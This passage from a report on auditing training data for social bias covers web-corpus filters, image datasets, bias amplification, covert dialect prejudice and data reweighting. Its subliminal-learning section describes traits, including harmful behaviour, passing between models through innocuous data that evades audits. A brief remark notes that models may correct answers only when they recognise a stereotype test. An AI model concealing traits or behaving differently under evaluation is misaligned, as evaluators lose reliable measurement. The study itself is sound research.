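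According to the classifier, the dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the corpora, excluding one restricted by its makers to educational text. The false matches inflate these figures and any dialect the classifier missed lowers them, but the figures are so small that the dialect would be rare even if the error were large.

Counting documents also does not show what kind of text they contain. Of the C4 texts in which the native speakers did see features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. The speakers judged that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes, though they agreed with each other on this no more often than chance would predict. Adding more text of this kind would raise the dialect's share of the corpus without representing its speakers any better.

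Different detectors can disagree about the same corpus. In C4, Elazar and colleagues found toxic language in 0.01% of documents with a word list and in 5.75% with a classifier. The low word-list figure is unsurprising, because C4's makers had already used many of the same words to filter out pages. A collection of scientific papers had the highest word-list figure of the ten corpora studied, at 17%. One explanation is that a single listed word was enough to count a whole document as toxic, and the typical paper was about 20 times as long as the typical document in C4.

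### The word list behind C4

Filtering is a design choice, and even a filter meant to remove prejudice can introduce it. C4's makers deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step to see what it had removed. The list had cut about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its subject. The researchers sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary and found that 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. The rest included some hate speech, but also pages about medicine, law, politics, religion and infant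 care.

The list did not affect all varieties of English equally.

| Variety, as labelled by the classifier | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The 42% figure calls for caution because many of the documents that this classifier labels as African American English are not in that dialect. For example, a page of search terms for pornography could be labelled as dialect and also contain a listed word. Deas and colleagues provide better evidence. They used a different program to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found that all of them became less frequent after the list was applied. The ranking of the most common features also changed, so the list may have affected some speakers more than others, depending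 on their region or class.

Dodge and colleagues also used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure how strongly 22 groups of identity words were associated with deletion by the list. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. In a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled documents were therefore of the kind the list was meant to remove. But the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage and dating, ordinary text that might have balanced the offensive and sexual material.

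Deas and colleagues found that the list also lowered the proportion of dialect texts that native speakers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce. But it missed listed words that writers had disguised with asterisks or odd spellings.

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to build such corpora. They published C4 both with and without the list's deletions, so that later developers could choose between them, and opened a forum for reporting problems. Elazar and colleagues found that half of the distinct documents in RedPajama came from C4, so developers who train on RedPajama still use text partly selected by the list.

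*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested C4's list and three other filters on sentences from about 100,000 English documents, drawn from newer web pages. It analysed the sentences that at least one filter flagged. Among these, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed. A second filter, a list of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

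Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure overstates how often people and filters disagree, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed with one another.

### LAION's pictures and captions

Collections for training image models pair each image with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-400M in 2021 as an open substitute for the unreleased collection OpenAI used to train CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. LAION-400M has 414 million pairs taken from Common Crawl. The captions are "alt text", the descriptions that website owners write for blind visitors. LAION used CLIP to discard pairs whose captions fit their images poorly.

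In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) first found that typing ordinary words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina" into LAION's search page brought up pornographic images. The search page used CLIP, so the software could have been at fault instead of the collection. The researchers therefore searched the captions directly and counted how many matching entries had one of seven terms, such as "porn", in the caption or web address.

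| Word in the caption | Entries | With a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

The seven terms included "hot" and "adult", which also occur in innocent captions, so the percentages are probably too high. The count still shows that the search software was not the only cause. LAION had also labeled each image for safety, and it rated 79% of the "Desi" entries with a listed term as unlikely to be unsafe. Some of those were no doubt harmless, but anyone relying on the label alone would have kept them all.

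Two years later, in *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a larger collection dilutes such material, as some developers assumed. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, which has 2.3 billion images with English captions. They sampled 100,000 captions from each file in both collections, for a total of 3.2 million from the first and 12.8 million from the second. They used the classifier pysentimiento to score each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and counted a caption if any score was above 0.5.

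Flagged captions made up 0.298% of LAION-400M and 0.344% of the larger LAION-2B-en, a relative increase of 15%. The researchers report a more cautious increase of about 12%, which compares the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M with the bottom of the margin for LAION-2B-en. The number of flagged captions was about 1.2 million in the smaller collection and roughly eight million in the larger one.

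Sampling error cannot explain the difference, but classifier error might. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged only three harmless captions in a thousand, the measured rate would be 0.3% even for a collection with no hateful captions. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.9 to a caption claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call merely partisan. The comparison is still fair if the classifier errs at the same rate in both collections, but Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how it handles different varieties of English.

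Size may not have caused the increase. LAION had lowered the CLIP score required for entry from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and add that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of the web. Their results show that this expansion made the captions slightly worse, but do not establish that expanding a collection generally does so.

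LAION withdrew its collections in December 2023, but not because of these findings. The Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B-en, contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION released a version without the known links in August 2024. Research on the originals has continued. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in the entire collection, so later auditors can count them without sampling, though the counts still depend on the accuracy of the labels.

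### ImageNet's categories of people

A dataset's categories can also contain prejudice. ImageNet's best-known version has 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people, but the full version has 21,841, including 2,832 for people. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English created in the last century, then searched the web for matching images and paid crowdworkers to check them. They tried to leave out categories marked as offensive in WordNet, but racial and sexual slurs remained.

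Two of ImageNet's creators were on the team that reviewed its 2,832 categories of people ten years later. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, the team (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) asked 12 graduate students from four countries to mark any category that was offensive in itself or could offend when applied to someone in a photograph, such as a sexual orientation or religion. The students marked 1,593 categories, which contained about 600,000 images. The researchers concluded that only 158 of the other 1,239 described something visible. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is a philanthropist, for example, so the images in that category mainly record what annotators think a philanthropist looks like.

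This audit could be more thorough than the others because the team reviewed a few thousand category names instead of millions of images. But twelve students at one university are a narrow group to decide what is offensive. Yang and colleagues planned to let visitors to ImageNet's website report other categories. They also had crowdworkers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in the remaining categories. For ethical reasons, they decided not to publish these labels, and proposed an online tool that would use them to give users a more balanced set of images.

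The team planned to delete the 1,593 unsafe categories and advised developers to train only on the 158. The full version of ImageNet released in 2021 has 19,167 categories, 2,674 fewer than before, which matches the number of person categories outside those 158. Birhane and colleagues list the withdrawal of two other image collections, Tiny Images and MS Celeb, among the results of such criticism.

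### Filters for "quality"

Many developers also filter web pages for quality, usually by training a classifier to prefer pages that resemble chosen examples of good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI used sources such as Wikipedia and books as the examples. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of the GPT-3 filter to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its ratings did not correspond well to other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary prizes.

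School newspapers are useful for this test because they have similar purposes and their writers are similar in age. Pupils in richer areas may have more help from teachers and editors, so part of the difference could come from the writing itself. Even then, a developer who wants a model to understand everyone has little reason to exclude the pupils who had less help.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web pages that a classifier had labelled as African American or white-aligned English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American English. But most of the filters rated transcripts of everyday conversation in the dialect above tweets and song lyrics. Such transcripts are rare on the web, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

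Some developers try to avoid the problem by starting with better sources. The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) mostly uses carefully edited and moderated material instead of Reddit and Common Crawl, in the hope of reducing harmful bias. This may well reduce insults, but the school-newspaper results suggest that a preference for polished writing introduces its own social bias. Filtering ordinary web text for quality also does little to remove insults. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most of the text flagged as harmful by toxicity detectors remained after several quality filters had run.

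Image filters have similar effects. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong and colleagues examined CommonPool, a large collection of web images. The standard filter, like LAION's, uses CLIP to keep only the images that best match their captions. They found that this filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ people and to regions outside the West, and that it tended to remove more from groups that were already underrepresented.

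A small difference in how a filter treats groups is enough to shrink a minority's share of a collection further. If a group appears in 5% of the images, and the filter keeps 20% of those but 30% of the others, the group's share falls to 3.4%. The filter's designers might never notice, because they judge it by how well the resulting models perform on tests such as recognising objects in ImageNet, and this loss may hardly affect those scores.

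### What outsiders cannot audit

Outsiders can audit only what developers release. Researchers continue to audit open corpora. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) adds labels for culture, language and region to FineWeb, an open corpus of web text, and *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces the dominance of American English from pretraining data to the text models produce. But Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data for GPT-4o or Llama 3 because the companies had not published it.

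When a company keeps its training data private, researchers study public substitutes, such as RedPajama for Llama's data or LAION-400M for CLIP's. They can only guess from a substitute what the original contains, because the company may have used other sources and filters. Secrecy also puts open developers at a disadvantage, because the public can count the slurs in LAION's captions but not those in a private collection, which may be better or worse.

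Even an open corpus normally contains only the text left after filtering, so nobody can tell from it which groups the filters removed. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list because its makers had published their scripts, though running them cost thousands of dollars. Stranisci and colleagues propose a cheaper solution in which developers publish, with each word list, how often it flags text about different groups.

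## Whether bias in the data predicts bias in the model

Counting the slurs in a corpus or the women in a hiring dataset protects people only if the counts indicate how the trained model will behave. They often do, but a model can also exaggerate the bias in its data or acquire a trait that no one could find by reading the data.

### Amplification

The standard measure of exaggeration, called bias amplification, comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs whose labels state what activity is going on and who is doing it. An activity's bias score for women is their share of the people doing it:

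*b*(activity, woman) = *c*(activity, woman) / [*c*(activity, woman) + *c*(activity, man)]

Here *c* is the number of pictures. The auditor calculates the score once from the training labels and once from the model's predictions for new pictures of the same kind. Amplification is the second score minus the first, for whichever sex was in the majority in the training data.

In the training pictures of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men. The model labelled 16% of the cooks in new pictures as men, so women's share rose by 17 percentage points. Across 212 activities, the share of the sex that was more common in training rose by an average of 5 points. The average rise was 7.2 points for activities in which that sex had made up at least 70% of the people. In a second collection, covering 66 kinds of object, it was 3.6 points. The results varied a lot, and only 46% of the activities showed any rise.

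A model can amplify bias by making sensible guesses. If it cannot tell whether a cook is a man or a woman, "woman" is the better guess because it will be right two times out of three. A model that recognises the cook's sex in half of the pictures and guesses "woman" in the rest would label about 16.5% of cooks as men. This is close to what Zhao and colleagues found, although their model may have reached its figure in another way.

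Image generators appeared to amplify bias even more, until Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined how people make the comparison. They studied Stable Diffusion, a model that produces pictures from written descriptions and learned from LAION's public collection of images and captions. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation, using this measure:

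*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

*G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, *T* was 25% and *G* was 10%, which are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

However, the prompts never mentioned sex, while 59.5% of the captions did. Captions mentioned it more often when the person's sex was unusual for the job. For example, they identified the sex of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers whose captions did not mention sex, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions more like the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

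| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Those that do not mention sex | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Those most similar that do not mention sex | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

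The last figure is low partly because many captions specified which sex to draw. For captions that did not, the figure was 2.05 points.

These results restore much of the link between bias in the data and bias in the model, but they also make that link harder to use for prediction. People who want a picture of an engineer type a short prompt and get pictures in which 10% of the engineers are women, whereas an auditor who counted every engineer in LAION would have predicted 25%. To predict well, the auditor would need to know what users will type, down to small differences in wording. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations in which the majority sex differed between the training data and the generated images, and the data predict those cases worst.

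### Tracing behaviour back to the data

A match between the proportions in the data and those in the output does not prove that one caused the other. The most direct test is to change the data, retrain the model and compare the results, as Ceccon and colleagues did when they deliberately added faults to tabular data about people. This can prove that the change affected that kind of model. But each question requires at least one new training run, and usually several to average out random variation. For a large language model, only the richest developers could afford this.

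Researchers can make the same comparison for a single training example. The influence of an example *z* on some output *f*, such as the score that a model gives to a qualified woman, is the average difference that including it makes:

influence(*z*) = E[*f* when trained on all the data] − E[*f* when trained on all the data except *z*]

The hypothetical firm's managers hired 10 of 20 qualified women, so a model given only sex and qualification scores such women at 50%. Removing the file of one rejected qualified woman leaves 10 hired out of 19, or 52.6%, so that file's influence is −2.6 points. Removing all ten such files raises the score to 100%, a change of 50 points, but adding up their individual influences accounts for only 26. Adding up the influence of single records can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a prejudice that affects many of them.

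Retraining a large model once for every document would take too much computation, so researchers estimate each document's influence instead. The estimates typically use gradients, which show how each example changes the model's settings during training. *TRAK* (2023) presents one such method and tests it on mT5, a language model from Google. The test trains mT5 further on a set of short articles and identifies the facts that it gets right only afterwards. The method must then find the articles that state each fact. This takes less computation than retraining, but the model may not have learned a fact from the articles that state it. The test would be harder to set up for a prejudice, because thousands of texts may each contribute a little without any of them stating it.

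The method that takes the least work is to search the training data for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that does this across trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the procedure. The tool divides the model's answer into tokens. From the start of each word, it looks up the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data, using an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that starts there. It trims the runs so that they do not break up words, and discards any that lie inside a longer match. For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it found passages such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

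Such a match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer. A missing match proves even less, because the tool finds only exact copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower at ranking the true source near the top. OLMoTrace also needs a public corpus and some text to match, so it can't be used when a model only gives numerical scores, such as 62 for one applicant and 75 for another.

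### Changing what a model reads

Few researchers can train a large model from scratch, but many can further train an existing one on chosen texts. Feng and colleagues did this with partisan news and forum posts in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They measured the models' political leanings from their responses to political statements, then used the models to detect hate speech and misinformation. Models with different leanings classified hate speech differently depending on its target, and misinformation differently depending on its source.

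Feng and colleagues stress that even non-toxic texts can have this effect if they contain ordinary opinions in slightly unequal proportions. An auditor who looked only for slurs and insults would therefore miss the cause. The researchers also caution that filtering out political opinions to fix the problem could amount to censorship.

More recent experiments use models whose training data are public, such as EleutherAI's Pythia, so researchers know what a model was trained on before the experiment. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small Pythia models further on invented documents in which people love bears more than any other animal. Changing these statements from the third person to the first gave the model a stronger preference for bears, even though a count of favourable mentions would have been the same in both cases.

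Tang and colleagues then used each model as a teacher for a second one, which was not trained on the documents. The first-person teachers preferred bears more strongly but passed on less of the preference. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the beginning also greatly reduced what the second model learned, but left the teacher about as biased. Neither the number of biased statements nor the teacher's own bias was enough to predict how biased the second model would be.

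### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from training data that doesn't mention it. They called this subliminal learning and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's. They reported the same effect with computer code and written reasoning, and with harmful behaviour as well as animal preferences.

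Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the student and teacher starting from the same model, and a simplified calculation shows why this should help. Let Δ be the small change in the settings of the shared model that gives the teacher its trait. Let *J* describe how the model's answers on the number task respond to small changes in its settings, so that the teacher's answers differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's settings by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's change is

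Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any task, even continuing lists of numbers, never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change and usually moves it partly in the same direction. If the two models start from different settings, the student has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The effect can be large. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with politicians as well as animals in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (September 2026). A version of Alibaba's Qwen model named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers after training on 10,000 lists of numbers from an ordinary teacher model, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher told to love Trump. Preferences for politicians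 transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and for some animals, training on numbers from a teacher told to love that animal made the model choose it less often. Ministral, a French model, showed almost no effect.

Inspecting the data would have revealed almost nothing. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple program to distinguish the number lists of a teacher with a preference from those of an ordinary one, and it achieved an AUC of 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing. A better detector might find more. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, and these still passed on 40–92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Part of the signal can therefore be how often the teacher uses each number, but an auditor who noticed an excess of one number would have no reason to connect it with an animal.

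Tang and colleagues also showed that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They varied what the teacher and student had in common and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no preference. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every control, and the typical gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
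|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting settings, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting settings, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting settings and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A different starting model gives considerable protection when the student trains on lists of numbers. It gave much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a richer signal that developers often use to train small models from large ones. There, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The student trained only on ordinary documents and its own continuations of them, screened for references to the animal, so even a perfect audit of the text would not have revealed the source.

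Some researchers think subliminal learning is too fragile to matter much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that uses less computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in a small model without LoRA, so it is not only an artefact of that method. But its dependence on context does limit it, and also makes auditing harder, because a test that uses the wrong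 prompt may miss the trait.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), for example, trained a chain of ten models, each on the filtered outputs of the one before. The original model expressed the trait in every answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the system prompt, the tenth model did not express it at all. Yet when the researchers added that model's internal changes to the original untrained model, the trait appeared even without the prompt. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits often surge and fade during training, so testing only the final model can also miss them. Inspecting the trained model's internal settings is more promising. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from those settings alone.

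Developers often train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. These experiments show that describing the contents of such data is not enough. A useful datasheet would also identify the model that wrote the text, the instructions it was given, and whether it shares a starting point with the model being trained. Developers should test the model that wrote the text for prejudice before they use its output, even if the output looks harmless. But most of these experiments so far concern animals, trees and politicians, and they do not establish that a prejudice against women or Black people would spread as easily.

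### Prejudice that tuning hides

Training data can also mislead in the opposite way if developers add examples of fair behaviour and the model learns to be fair only where those examples apply. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared language models' statements about Black Americans with their judgements of people who write in African American English. They showed 12 models tweets in the dialect and in standard English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and asked about the writer without mentioning race.

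GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", when asked openly about African Americans, but only negative ones, such as "lazy", when judging writers of African American English by dialect alone. The models in the study also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, the models convicted writers of African American English 68.7% of the time and writers of standard English 62.1%. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. These trials are unrealistic, but they isolate the effect of dialect. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not fully explain the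 results.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models chose when asked openly improved from 0.22 to 1.05. The adjectives prompted by dialect changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. The two models may differ in more than human feedback, but larger models also showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out and train against open racism because they recognise it, while common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally, though they did not test this explanation by retraining. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to the scarcity of the dialect in pretraining data and its low scores from reward models as further causes.

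*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts a test that psychologists have used to study the same split in people. The model receives a mixed list of words about, for example, home and office, and must write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern the home plus the share of Ben's that concern the office, minus 1. A complete stereotype scores 1 and an even division scores 0.

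GPT-4 seemed almost free of bias on standard tests. When a question did not contain enough information to choose between two people, it correctly said so 98% of the time. But in the word test, it attached all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They found weaker bias when the models made decisions, such as which of two invented candidates should apply for an executive post and which for a secretarial one. One weakness of the word test is that "black" and "dark" have unpleasant associations unrelated to people. The bias was smaller when the test used African or Arab names instead, but it did not disappear.

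Later models show less bias on this test if they reason before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test for the 15 stereotypes with the most consistent bias, using models with and without written reasoning.

| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
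| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

OpenAI's two results come from different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them. Reasoning had no similar effect on words that are unrelated to social groups but tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause". The models may therefore be recognising tests about stereotypes and correcting their answers, which would help less when a stereotype is harder to recognise.

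*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models by replacing labels such as "Muslim" with cues such as "prays namaz", after checking that people understood what each cue implied. When the correct answer was that nobody could know, models with public weights showed more than six times as much bias with cues as with labels. A small Llama model, for example, declined to answer when the question contained the word "Muslim" or the name Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day. Caste produced the most bias and sex the least. Asking the models to reason or to avoid bias did not help much. Showing them examples of good answers cut the bias by 79%, but caste remained far worse than the rest. Race is missing from the results because people did not agree on what the proposed cues meant.

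Dialect prejudice has also persisted. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the dialect worse, and the difference grew when they saw both tweets in a pair together, much as they might see applicants together when an employer uses them for ranking. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues found more bias when they named the dialect. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when models were asked openly, but in word tests most of them attached negative words to "transgender" and positive ones to "cisgender".

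None of these studies covers the newest models of late 2026. Their results do not contradict the finding by Gao and colleagues that recent models favour applicants with Black-sounding names. Names are a familiar way to test for discrimination, so developers may have trained their models to counter name-based bias.

### Bias from the training procedure

Two developers who start with the same pretraining corpus can end up with differently biased models because of tuning or many other steps. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker argued that developers use the data as an excuse to ignore their own choices. Hooker thinks nobody can fully repair a large dataset, because it has too many groups and most records do not identify them, so developers should also ask whether the model's design, the length of training or later changes make bias worse.

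The main evidence comes from experiments on compression by Hooker and colleagues. They trained models to recognise images, then made them smaller by removing most of their internal connections. Average accuracy barely fell, but the new errors were concentrated in unusual images and in groups with few examples. Such harm is easy to miss in an average. If a group makes up 1% of the test images and accuracy on it falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. The original and compressed models had learned from the same images, so an audit of the data could not have distinguished between them. *AI biases as asymmetries*, a review of the field, likewise traces biases in language models to their architecture and training methods as well as their data.

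However, these choices seem to act mostly on bias that is already in the data. Compression harmed the groups that had few examples, so better coverage would probably have reduced the damage. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) points out that much simpler programs learned human prejudices from large collections of text years before chatbots existed. Those programs had little in common with modern language models except the kind of text they learned from, which suggests that the text is the main source of the prejudice. Ceccon and colleagues' results on income data also support this view, since planting wrong labels widened the gap between men and women far more than choosing a different type of model did.

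Hooker's critics are probably right that most prejudice in models comes from the data. But knowing this isn't enough to decide whether a particular model is safe to use, because the training procedure's smaller effect can still turn an acceptable gap between groups into an illegal one.

### When to test the model as well

An output audit tests how a finished system treats different groups, without looking at its data. Compression and subliminal learning are the strongest reasons to do one. Compression leaves the training data unchanged, and in subliminal learning the data look harmless, so the auditor has to test the system after its last modification. If the system learned from another model, the auditor has to test that model too.

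Amplification and covert prejudice affect how the auditor should test. Suppose the firm buys a language model to rank cover letters. The audit should use the firm's own system prompt and realistic letters, vary indirect cues such as dialect or club membership, and have the model compare letters side by side if that is how the firm will use it. Asking the model whether women make good engineers would reveal little.

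But an output audit cannot replace the data audit. If the test used the managers' past decisions as labels, only someone who had examined where those labels came from would know that the test was worthless.

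## Correcting the data and what follows

Once an audit has traced an unfair gap to the training data, developers can change the data and retrain the model. The right change depends on what is wrong with the data. Collecting more records helps when a group is underrepresented, as with the hospital model that learned from too few women's heart attacks. It does not help the hypothetical firm, whose managers hired 30 of 60 men but only 10 of 40 women, although half of each group was qualified. Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues suggested that adding records with this kind of label bias may even do harm.

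The most direct remedy is to correct the wrong labels. If the firm knew who had been qualified, it could relabel the ten qualified women it rejected. Both groups would then have a favourable rate of 50%, and nothing in the file would lead a model trained on it to treat them differently. But the firm would need independent evidence about people it turned away, perhaps years ago, so many techniques for correcting data try to do without it.

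### Changing the labels or the weights

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes several ways to eliminate the demographic parity gap in training data. They keep the total number of favourable labels the same, because a bank has a limited number of loans and a university a limited number of places.

One method, which they call massaging, changes labels in pairs. For each rejected woman relabelled "hired", it relabels one hired man "rejected". The number of pairs is

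*M* = gap × women × men / everyone = 0.25 × 40 × 60 / 100 = 6

A preliminary model ranks the applicants by how likely the managers were to hire them. The method then relabels the highest-scoring rejected women as hired and the lowest-scoring hired men as rejected. At the firm, it would relabel six qualified women as hired, because they resemble the women whom the managers hired. But all 30 hired men were qualified, so relabelling six of them as rejected would add six errors. The file would still have ten wrong labels, four for women and six for men. It would be no more accurate than before, but it would be fairer between the sexes, since 80% of the qualified people in each group would now have a favourable label.

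Reweighting leaves the labels alone and makes some records count for more than others in training. Each combination of sex *s* and label *y* gets a weight equal to its expected share of the file, if hiring had nothing to do with sex, divided by its actual share:

*w*(*s*, *y*) = Pr(*s*) × Pr(*y*) / Pr(*s*, *y*)

Women make up 40% of the firm's file, and hired people also make up 40%, so hired women should make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of it. They make up 10%, which gives them a weight of 16 / 10 = 1.6.

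| | Files | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Rejected men | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Hired women | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |

The hired men now count as 24 out of 60 and the hired women as 16 out of 40, so both groups have a hiring rate of 40%. But half of each group was qualified, and ten qualified women still have the label "rejected". Counted by weight, the managers hired all the qualified men but only 16 of 24 qualified women. The file therefore still has an equal opportunity gap of 33 percentage points, even though its demographic parity gap is zero.

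Whether the remaining error does any harm depends on the firm's cutoff for interviews. In the earlier example, where most of the women and few of the men belonged to a club, a model without the sex column scored qualified members at 57% and other qualified applicants at 97%. Reweighting raises the qualified members' score to 70%. If the firm interviews everyone who scores above 60%, all 50 qualified applicants now get an interview, and the equal opportunity gap falls from 80 points to zero. If the cutoff is 75%, the qualified members still miss it and the gap stays at 80 points.

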